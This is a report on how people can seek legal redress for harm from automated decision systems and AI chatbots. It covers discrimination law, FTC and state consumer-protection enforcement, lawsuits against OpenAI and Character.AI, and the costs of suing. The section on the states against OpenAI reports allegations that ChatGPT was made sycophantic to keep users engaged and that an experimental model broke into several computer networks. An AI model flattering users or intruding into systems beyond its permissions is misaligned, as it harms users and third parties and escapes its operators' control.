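EU law forbids indirect discrimination, which happens when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. EU law has no four-fifths test, and a claimant can rely on evidence other than statistics.

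The EU's equality directives also help claimants who cannot see the evidence. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that employers need not tell rejected applicants about the successful candidate, but that a court may count a refusal to give any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. A company that keeps its algorithm secret therefore risks having that secrecy count against it in an EU court, a risk that an American defendant does not face.

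Deliveroo lost a discrimination case in Italy over the algorithm that ranked its riders. Riders booked their shifts through an app, and those with the best scores chose first. Riders lost points if they cancelled a shift less than 24 hours beforehand, whatever the reason, so going on strike could reduce their future work. Three unions from the CGIL confederation sued in their own names, without needing an individual rider to come forward. On 31 December 2020 the Tribunal of Bologna found that the ranking indirectly discriminated against riders who took part in strikes. Deliveroo had not explained in detail how the system calculated scores, and the tribunal held this against it. The company had to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling, though it said it had already stopped using the system.

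People can complain for free to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, whose judgments are not binding. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that the exam-monitoring software Proctorio recognised Pocornie's face only under a bright lamp. In December 2022 the Institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination and gave the university a chance to rebut it. The university submitted its log data, and in October 2023 the Institute concluded that the software had not disadvantaged Pocornie, but criticised how the university had handled the complaint.

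Because of the presumption, the university had to produce evidence that a student could not have obtained alone, though that evidence favoured the university. The result is weaker evidence about Proctorio in general, because it concerned one student's exams.

The Institute has since examined two other systems. The dating app Breeze asked for an assessment of its matching algorithm, and in 2023 the Institute said Breeze could and should adjust it to prevent racial discrimination. In February 2025, after a complaint by the women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann and the campaign group Global Witness, the Institute found that Facebook's system for showing job adverts discriminated indirectly by sex. Global Witness had bought adverts without asking Facebook to target either sex, and Facebook had shown receptionist jobs mostly to women and mechanic jobs mostly to men. Outsiders could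 run that test because anyone can buy an advert, but they would find it harder to test a hiring system because they could not so easily obtain a thousand job applications.

### How many claims there are

No published database counts discrimination claims against algorithms across courts and agencies. The nearest figure is the 22 federal opinions on discrimination or fairness that Yu and Hutson found. That may overstate the number of disputes, since one long case can produce many opinions. Lin had issued several in the Workday case by April 2026, when the search ended. But the search could not have found Earnest, which settled in a state court.

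The EEOC receives more than 80,000 complaints a year, but its published statistics sort them by protected trait and type of conduct. An applicant rejected by software because of age is therefore counted with applicants rejected by managers for the same reason.

### How the federal government withdrew

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to enforcing disparate-impact law and to review their pending cases. The EEOC gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact, and told them to send the complainants a notice that they could sue for themselves. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes.

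None of this changed the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can take it out, so private claims continue. But individuals have lost the help of the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit starts. They have also lost federal support in private lawsuits. In January 2023 the Justice Department and the federal housing department filed a statement in the SafeRent case supporting the tenants' reading of the law, and the EEOC made a similar filing in support of Mobley a year later.

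The agencies' earlier work still has some effect. Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants could bring disparate-impact claims over age, partly because the EEOC had long interpreted the law that way. AARP, a private organisation that represents older Americans, also filed arguments supporting the theory in the Workday case, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports.

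States can also use federal standards themselves. The Earnest settlement came less than three months after the president's order. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and treated each violation as an unfair practice under Massachusetts consumer-protection law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers since October 2026 from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

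### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado went further than any other state with its AI Act of 2024, which would have required companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced this duty, which was postponed to the end of June 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and on 14 May Colorado repealed and replaced it (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The duty never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well the attorney general could have enforced it.

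The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has more specific duties, described in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Companies must tell people before using automated technology in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for meaningful human review.

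Individuals still cannot sue under the act. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 must give companies 60 days to correct a breach unless it was deliberate or repeated. People who think an algorithm discriminated against them can sue under Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law. In those cases, the new act divides liability between the developer and the company using the tool according to fault. Plaintiffs might find the 30-day explanation useful as evidence.

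The act covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general's office has proposed both a low and a high threshold for material influence. A hearing on the draft rules was due on 26 October. Mills (2026) reported that month in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit against the earlier act.

### What the cases that advanced had in common

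In each case that led to a payment or survived a serious attempt to dismiss it, one practice affected many people in the same way. That made the claim worth the cost of experts and lawyers, and let everyone rely on the same evidence. An organisation also backed each case at some stage.

| Case | Shared practice | Organisations that helped | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | One vendor's tools at many employers | EEOC (until the federal retreat), AARP | Repeated, very fast rejections |
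| SafeRent | A score that landlords could not adjust | Anti-poverty agency, legal aid lawyers, federal departments | A refusal that mentioned an outside screening service |
| iTutorGroup | A fixed age limit | EEOC | An applicant changed a date of birth |
| Earnest | A variable in one lending model | State attorney general | Official investigation |
| Deliveroo, Bologna | One ranking system for all riders | Three unions | Riders knew that late cancellations cost them points |

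Pocornie's complaint is a partial exception. The Dutch procedure is free and shifts the burden of proof, which allowed a single student to establish a presumption of discrimination, but the claim about the software then failed.

The pattern could partly reflect which cases become known. Databases don't record the rejected applicants whom lawyers turn down, and some of their claims may also have involved a widely used tool. Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern, because disparate impact is expensive to prove. An applicant with one rejection from one employer has no statistics, and hiring an expert to compile them would cost more than most claims are worth.

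Workday is now trying to show that the applicants suing it were not subject to a shared practice. If Judge Lin agrees in March that each employer's settings make every rejection a separate question, the 15,000 people who joined the age discrimination claim will have to sue individually or give up.

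## What have consumer-protection authorities done about AI?

A consumer-protection authority can demand a company's records before suing, while a rejected job applicant usually has to sue before seeing any. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general have used their powers against AI companies many times, mostly over false advertising. They have seldom acted because an AI system itself hurt people, and the FTC withdrew one of its few orders of that kind a year after issuing it. In 2026 the states took the lead, and at least ten of them sued OpenAI.

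### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress did not define deception, so the FTC uses the definition in a policy statement it issued in 1983. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to influence their choices. Omissions can also be deceptive, and the FTC's examples include selling a systematically defective product without adequate disclosure.

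Congress limited what the FTC may call unfair. A practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

To establish deception, an authority compares what a company led people to believe with the facts. Unfairness is a broader principle and usually harder to apply, because the authority needs evidence of harm and must then weigh that harm against the benefits.

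Only the FTC can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act. Congress debated a private right of action in 1914, and some members seem to have thought the act contained one, but courts decided otherwise (Gilles, *The Private Attorney General in a Time of Hyper-Polarized Politics*). From the 1960s, the states filled the gap with their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Nearly all of these let consumers sue, and some allow triple damages for deliberate breaches. Their strength varies, and the National Consumer Law Center (2018) found significant gaps in almost every state's law.

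The FTC also has limited power to penalize first offenses. Facebook paid the agency's best-known penalty, $5 billion, for breaking an earlier FTC order. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the agency from going straight to court for money from first-time offenders. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) explains that the FTC must now win an administrative order first, unless the company has broken a specific rule or statute. The agency can seek a penalty for a first, knowing breach of a detailed rule, but not for a first breach of the general principle. Companies can still agree to pay as part of a settlement.

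### Rite Aid

The clearest use of unfairness against an AI system was the FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the company collected tens of thousands of images for its database, many of them low-quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories.

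Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched customers with people the company had listed because of incidents thousands of miles away. Employees acted on these matches by following customers, searching them, calling the police or accusing them in front of their families. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

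These allegations fit the unfairness test closely. Customers could hardly avoid the harm, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. The company had not checked the software's accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterwards, so it would have struggled to show that the benefits outweighed the harm. A customer wrongly accused of theft could not have known about the system or the missing checks.

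Rite Aid settled without having to pay anything. It accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum, which had allegedly misled users about facial recognition, to delete models trained on their photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty, which the FTC could seek because children's online privacy has its own detailed rule. Deletion takes away what a company gained from misusing data, so it is less obviously suited to a model that was trained lawfully but behaves badly.

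### The deception cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed any lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming that it could replace professionals unless it had evidence.

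Three other cases concerned schemes that promised easy income from online shops supposedly run with AI. The FTC put customers' losses at $25 million or more in Ascend Ecom and at more than $15.9 million in FBA Machine. In these cases, "AI" was largely a marketing term. The law firm Arnold & Porter regarded the DoNotPay case and the three schemes as routine deceptive marketing (*FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses*, 2024).

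The fifth case, against the writing tool Rytr, was different, because the FTC objected to what the software could produce.

| Case | Test | What the company allegedly did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Deception | Misled users about facial recognition | Deleted models |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Unfairness | Used error-prone facial recognition without safeguards | Five-year ban, deletion |
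| DoNotPay (2024) | Deception | Claimed a chatbot could replace a lawyer | $193,000, limits on claims |
| Three online-shop schemes (2024) | Deception | Promised income from AI-run shops | Courts halted all three |
| Rytr (2024) | Both | Sold a tool that could write fake reviews | FTC withdrew the order in 2025 |
| Cox Media Group and two others (2026) | Deception | Made false claims about an "AI-powered" marketing service | $930,000 in total |

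The FTC's AI cases have mostly been about deception. Its 2024 announcement lists five new cases and five earlier ones, and in all but two (Rite Aid and Rytr) the main complaint was that a company had misled its customers. The FTC chose which cases to list, so this proportion is only rough. The latest action, a settlement with Cox Media Group and two other firms over a service called "Active Listening", fits the pattern and was finalised in August 2026 (FTC, 2026).

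Enforcers favor deception cases because they can judge a company by its own claims. Once DoNotPay had compared its chatbot to a lawyer, the FTC could ask what evidence it had for the comparison.

But this approach mainly protects customers, and the people an AI system harms are often not its customers. A shopper whom Rite Aid's cameras misidentified had not relied on any claim about the cameras, and the same is true of a tenant with a bad screening score. A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, although it may still face action for leaving out something important.

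### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sold a general AI writing tool with a feature for producing reviews and testimonials. The FTC alleged that the reviews contained specific details that customers had not entered, and that some customers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. It argued that Rytr was giving others the means to deceive, and that flooding the market with fake reviews was unfair. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature, and the commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two.

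In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two main legal reasons. First, a supplier of a tool is liable for deception if the tool is inherently deceptive or if the supplier has reason to know that a buyer will misuse it, and the FTC had not alleged enough to show either. Second, on the unfairness claim, the FTC had not shown that the tool was likely to injure consumers, and had dismissed its legitimate uses without evidence. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who voted against the case in 2024, had argued that the same reasoning would make pencil and printer manufacturers liable.

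The legal criticism has some force, because the original complaint did not identify any published false review. But neither the statute nor the facts had changed in the intervening year. Ferguson now chaired the FTC, and the White House had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to look for past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), Ferguson and one other Republican were the only sitting members of the five-seat commission.

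In its order reversing the Rytr settlement, the FTC named DoNotPay as the sort of AI case it will keep bringing. Unfairness looks less secure as a basis for AI cases. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the agency to want evidence of consumer harm before using it again (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). The Rite Aid case would probably still qualify because customers had been searched and accused, but a case about harm that has not yet happened might not.

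In July 2026 the FTC went further and proposed using its deception authority against companies that comply with certain state AI laws. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the FTC's theory that consumers expect AI systems to give accurate answers, so a company that deliberately steers its outputs away from what they expect may be deceiving them, even if a state law requires the change. A lender that adjusted its model to narrow a racial gap might have to defend the adjustment against a deception claim. The FTC gave Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that federal law could override, although Colorado had already replaced it.

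State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC to drop the proposal, arguing that it rests on the flawed premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also objected that the statement was vague enough to let officials put improper pressure on developers and would make the FTC a judge of which AI answers are accurate (EFF, 2026).

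Gilles had warned in 2023 that one administration could easily undo another's consumer-protection work, and proposed giving individuals a right to sue under section 5 that they could not waive by contract. Gilles argues that private claimants would enforce the law more steadily because people suffer harm whichever party is in power. Businesses reply that private suits under state law already produce unpredictable results and raise prices. Rytr is a hard case for the proposal, because a private claimant would have needed to find an injury that the FTC itself did not identify.

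### Claims about accuracy in Texas and Italy

State attorneys general can usually seek penalties without first winning an order, so they have a stronger hand than the FTC against a first offence. They do not always use it. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, hallucinations being false statements that an AI system makes up. The attorney general's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to warn hospitals about harmful uses of its products. (Texas has won far larger sums under a separate law on biometric data.)

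The claim that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries was easy to challenge because it was precise. To be 95% confident in it, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, and an investigator can ask to see that test.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek in 2025 for failing to warn users clearly enough about hallucinations. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to improving its warnings. While investigating Meta under competition law, the authority ordered the company in December 2025 to suspend contract terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

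### The states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, the states demanded records on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of health data, and its treatment of children and older people. They also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

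Unlike an Uber driver's request for their own data, the subpoena covers the company's conduct towards all its users and does not require any of them to complain.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as the familiar one that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI made its models flattering and human-like to keep people using them, and collected children's data without proper consent.

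Much of the case rests on OpenAI's own statements. The states point to its age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and they say it broke a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also cite whistleblowers as evidence that the company knew about the dangers. Iowa adds a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. All the suits refer to an incident at the AI company Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states says that in July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks, including Hugging Face's.

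OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The states want financial penalties and, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), court-ordered safeguards.

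A court may find these claims harder to judge than Pieces's "less than 1 in 100,000", which is either true or false. "Safe" is vaguer, and companies often defend such words as general praise that no reasonable buyer takes literally. The states will probably do better with specific promises, such as the one about computing power, but they would have to show that those promises mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT.

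Politics has also shaped this litigation, but differently from the FTC's. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), while a Democrat leads the 42-state investigation. Each state controls its own case, so a change of government in one does not end the others. By 25 October Texas had sued as well.

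The states also share the work. The eight suits contain long identical passages and have the same outside lawyers. The suits are modeled on the litigation against Meta over children's safety, which ended in an $18 billion settlement (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A small state could hardly have prepared such a case alone.

### Private suits over chatbots

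Individuals have sued over chatbots far more readily than over automated decisions, and OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits. In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven in California on behalf of teenagers and adults. Their central allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). Tech Justice Law filed another four on the same day as the eight states. A California court is handling many of these cases together.

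These suits rest mainly on product liability and negligence, which are older and broader than consumer-protection law. Under product liability, a company is liable for a defective design or a missing warning, and under negligence, for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant doesn't have to identify false advertising, but does have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury. The states normally have to show only that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead people.

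Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim over the death of a 14-year-old user proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a verdict on whether the chatbot caused the death.

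Some private claimants do allege deception. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who say OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

Plaintiffs in the chatbot suits avoid several of the obstacles that stop rejected applicants. A death or a psychiatric crisis is impossible to overlook, and the amount at stake justifies hiring experts. Families may also find the conversations on a phone or computer, which gives them important evidence before they request anything from OpenAI. But the conversations cannot establish whether the person would have come to harm without them, and OpenAI is likely to contest that in every case.

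## Why do people who hold these rights rarely sue?

Suing over one automated decision usually costs more than the person could win. But most people probably never get as far as weighing that cost, because they don't learn that software was involved, or they ask about the decision and get a poor answer.

### Finding out

People can only challenge a system if they know it affected them. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) treats not knowing as the first obstacle to redress, since organisations often don't disclose that they use AI and the harm can take time to show. Sometimes people don't even know that their data is being collected. *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI* (Häuselmann, 2024) gives the example of software that infers health or mood from recorded speech, when the speakers often don't know they are being recorded.

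People also need to know they have a right. *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 201 academic papers, news articles and other sources on how data rights work in practice. In a large Eurobarometer survey, the right to avoid automated decisions was one of the two least known GDPR rights. Low awareness looks fairly easy to fix. In one experiment, 80% of American and 64% of British participants had an "extremely clear" understanding of the right after a short video about it.

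People who know about a right may still not use it. Before the GDPR took effect, about 40% of people in one study said they would definitely use its right to have data deleted, but one and two years later only about 15% had done so. Suing is far harder than asking for deletion, so presumably a much smaller share of people follow through on it. Some people in these studies found explanations of automated decisions boring or irrelevant.

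All of this concerns knowledge of the law. People also sometimes fail to notice that software has decided something about them, but the evidence on how often this happens is mostly examples, such as the borrowers whom Earnest refused without mentioning the variables its model used.

### When a human signs off

Article 22 may still not apply to someone who knows about the software, because an employee approved the result. Edwards and Veale argued in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), just before the GDPR took effect, that the systems behind important decisions are rarely fully automated, even though the human's part is often nominal. The SCHUFA ruling and closer scrutiny by authorities have since made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 this way. But the review happens inside the company, so the claimant has to dispute it without having seen it.

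Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to information about the automated decisions covered by Article 22, which applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can therefore reply that a human was involved and that it has nothing to explain. *The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) argues that people could also demand an explanation of partly automated decisions, but a claimant might have to go to court to establish that.

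No one seems to have counted how many systems escape Article 22 this way. This obstacle cannot be the only reason people rarely sue, because anti-discrimination law applies whether or not a human approved the decision, and individuals seldom use it against algorithms either.

### Weak answers to access requests

Between December 2020 and July 2021, Custers and Heijne interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations and asked the data protection authorities of 30 European countries what companies disclose when people request information about automated decisions. Twenty-one authorities replied.

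Only ten authorities answered whether companies describe how their algorithms work, as the GDPR requires, and seven of them said that companies generally do not. Eight answered a question about the consequences of a decision, and only one had seen companies list the pros and cons for the person concerned. Ten of the 21 authorities reported that companies had invoked trade secrets or intellectual property when people complained about access. The French authority noted that some companies did so without explaining how disclosure would reveal a secret.

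Data protection authorities had received hardly any complaints about access to information on automated decisions. Around half of the authorities kept statistics on access complaints, and only two of these mentioned a complaint involving automated decisions, one in Malta and one in Spain. The Maltese complaint predated the GDPR. In the Spanish case, a person who had been refused a credit card by Caixabank's payments company complained that its answer to their access request was incomplete, and the authority ordered the company to answer in full.

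Ten replies are too few to estimate a percentage for Europe, and authorities hear only about the disputes people bring to them. This could bias the results either way, since people who get a good answer from a company don't complain, and neither do people who give up after a bad one. The survey also predates the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on what an explanation must contain, so practice may have improved.

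Researchers have gathered better evidence by sending companies real requests, though most of it concerns access to personal data in general. Potter and colleagues report that companies usually answered within the GDPR's one-month deadline but often left data out. Some sectors did much worse; in one 2019 study, for example, only 41% of popular German mobile apps supplied a copy of the user's data within a month. Edwards and Veale thought access requests were mainly useful to journalists and insiders who knew how a company organised its data.

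### Proving the claim

Even a full explanation of a decision may not show people whether they have grounds to sue. If a lender truthfully tells a rejected applicant that their income was too low and that they had moved house too often, the applicant still can't tell whether penalising people who move house puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage. Edwards and Veale point out that bias may be visible only across all of a system's users. Applicants could compare the explanations they received, but they would first have to find one another.

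Trade secrecy makes it harder to get this wider evidence from the company. When Custers and Heijne did their survey, Hungarian law gave trade secrets absolute protection. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling forbids that protection where it blocks every request. In the US, the clearest evidence of this is still that courts usually refuse to release the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA program.

### One-shotters and repeat players

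Lawsuits take time, money and expertise. Edwards and Veale add that people generally lack access to legal aid, and that data protection authorities may not have the staff or knowledge to make up for it.

Companies have legal costs too, but they can spread them over many disputes. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who go often. A one-shotter's claim tends to be either so large that losing it would be a disaster or too small to justify the cost of suing. A repeat player can withstand an occasional loss, employs lawyers who know the field, and can write its contracts and design its records with future disputes in mind.

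Companies that make automated decisions are repeat players in this sense. Earnest wrote the list of reasons its staff chose from when refusing a loan, and Workday decided what data its software would keep about applicants. Those choices can make a claim harder even if neither company meant to obstruct anyone.

Galanter called the essay speculative, and it long predates this kind of software. But we can check its point about small claims with arithmetic once we know what a breach is worth.

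### Damages in Europe

The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial or other damage caused by a breach of its rules. The leading case on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *UI v Österreichische Post AG* (2023). From 2017, Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data, and sold the resulting address lists for targeted advertising. It inferred that the claimant had a strong affinity with one party. The company did not share this inference with anyone, but the claimant was offended and upset, and sued for €1,000 and an order to stop processing his data.

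Austrian courts granted the order but refused compensation, because national law compensated hurt feelings only above a certain level of seriousness. The Court of Justice held that claimants must prove that the breach caused them damage, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a threshold of seriousness.

Claimants can therefore sue over minor harm if they can prove it. Each country's courts decide the amount under their own rules, and the GDPR does not require punitive damages, so a claimant cannot count on getting more because the company behaved badly. A commentary in EU Law Live agreed with critics that the judges could have been much clearer about what counts as non-material damage. In Britain, which the ruling does not bind, Panopticon's *GDPR compensation claims* described judges as often sceptical of such claims.

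The claimant in *Österreichische Post* sought €1,000 and was a lawyer who represented himself. Someone who had to hire a lawyer would have paid for one through three levels of Austrian courts and then at the EU's highest court, which ruled nearly three years after the first judgment and sent the case back to Austria.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (March 2026) helped claimants in one way and companies in another. It concerned someone who signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for access to their data 13 days later. The company refused, saying the person routinely signed up for newsletters in order to demand data and then compensation. The claimant sought at least €1,000.

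In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company can owe damages merely for refusing people access to their data, and that uncertainty about what has happened to the data can count as damage. But claimants must prove that they suffered the damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its main cause. A company may also refuse even a first request if it can show that the person's aim was to manufacture a claim, though only in exceptional cases, according to the judgment's summary.

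The ruling helps people with a genuine grievance overall, because a company that ignores their request now takes a financial risk. But the obvious way for one person to gain a repeat player's advantages is to make many small claims, and a company can use a history of such claims as evidence of abuse.

### Concrete harm in the US

American federal courts are stricter about who may sue. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021), the credit agency TransUnion sold a product that added a "potential match" alert to a person's file if their name matched one on a US Treasury list of people such as terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. According to National Review, a jury awarded them more than $60 million, or over $7,300 each, and an appeal court reduced the total to around $40 million.

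In June 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court removed most of these people from the main claim in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about only 1,853 of them. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in an internal file, and the Court held 5–4 that they had suffered no concrete harm. All 8,185 also complained about defects in letters TransUnion had sent them, but only Ramirez had shown that those defects caused harm.

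Under this test, as the Federalist Society summarises it, the harm must resemble one for which American courts have traditionally allowed lawsuits. Damage to reputation qualifies, but a risk of future harm alone doesn't support a claim for damages. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that a violation of a person's private right had historically been enough to sue.

The Austrian claimant was in much the same position as the 6,332, since the postal company had kept its inference to itself. In the EU that person could still try to prove that being upset was damage, but a US federal court would probably have dismissed the claim for money. (State courts can set their own rules on who may sue.)

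*TransUnion* is a bigger problem for people with a false score that nobody has used yet, and for people who never received a legally required notice or explanation, than for people refused a job or a loan by software. Even if the company broke the law, a federal court may not let the first two groups claim damages. People refused a job or a loan have usually suffered a concrete harm, so the ruling is not their main problem.

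### The claimant's calculation

The figures in this example are invented, except for the €1,000, which is what the claimants in both European cases asked for. Suppose a claimant has a 30% chance of winning €1,000 and must spend €3,000 on the case. The expected award is €300, so the claimant would lose €2,700 on average by suing. Even a claimant certain to win would lose €2,000.

In many European countries the loser pays the winner's costs, which makes very strong cases more worth bringing and weak ones less so. If the company also spends €3,000, the claimant has a 30% chance of gaining €1,000 and a 70% chance of losing €6,000. The expected value falls to −€3,900, and the claimant would need about an 86% chance of winning to break even.

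Suppose 5,000 people with the same complaint bring one case that costs €1 million. Together, their claims are worth €1.5 million on average, which leaves €500,000 after costs.

| Illustrative case | Average award | Average costs | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claimant who pays only their own costs | €300 | €3,000 | −€2,700 |
| One claimant, loser pays both sides | €300 | €4,200 | −€3,900 |
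| 5,000 claimants in one case | €1,500,000 | €1,000,000 | +€500,000 |
| The same case if only 23% may sue, as in *TransUnion* | about €340,000 | €1,000,000 | about −€660,000 |

The pooled case needs at least 3,334 claimants to pay for itself, so a ruling on who may sue can end it. Because the claimants all rely on the same argument, they win or lose together, and whoever funds the case has a 70% chance of losing the whole €1 million. The case therefore needs a backer who can absorb that loss.

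If someone lost or was refused a job because of the decision, their lost wages can far exceed €1,000. But they may have to pay far more than €3,000 for a statistical study of the employer's applicants. A claimant can also win something other than money. The Austrian claimant got an order against the postal company, and some people would pay €3,000 for that.

### Arbitration and settlement

Many American consumers and workers have agreed to contracts that send disputes to private arbitration, and many of these contracts also forbid group claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld such a ban despite a California rule that would have made it unenforceable. In the invented example, a person who could have sued with 5,000 others would have to bring the claim alone under such a clause, and would lose money doing so.

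Arbitration clauses normally bind only people who have a contract with the company. A shopper whom Rite Aid's cameras misidentified, for example, had not agreed to anything. EU consumer law also makes these clauses much harder to impose, so they explain little of why people in Europe rarely sue. Arbitration rarely produces a public judgment, so it is hard to tell how many disputes over automated decisions end that way.

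Claims that survive these obstacles often settle. Galanter argued that "repeat players", who litigate often, settle the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fight those they expect to win, so the case law shifts in their favour over time. Someone who sues only once has little use for a precedent and good reason to take the money. iTutorGroup, SafeRent, Earnest and Character.AI all settled, which fits the theory, though a company might also settle to save on legal fees.

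Settlements compensate some people, but they leave the next claimant's lawyer with no ruling to help estimate the chance of winning. A lawyer who cannot tell whether that chance is 10% or 50% will probably turn down a small case. The lack of rulings therefore probably deters claims, but the effect would be hard to measure.

### Are few people harmed?

Perhaps few people sue because few have been wronged by software. Many automated decisions are correct, and many mistakes are trivial. Potter and colleagues also found that people use their data rights more when the data matter to them, as with genetic information. People do sue over grave injuries, as in the chatbot cases.

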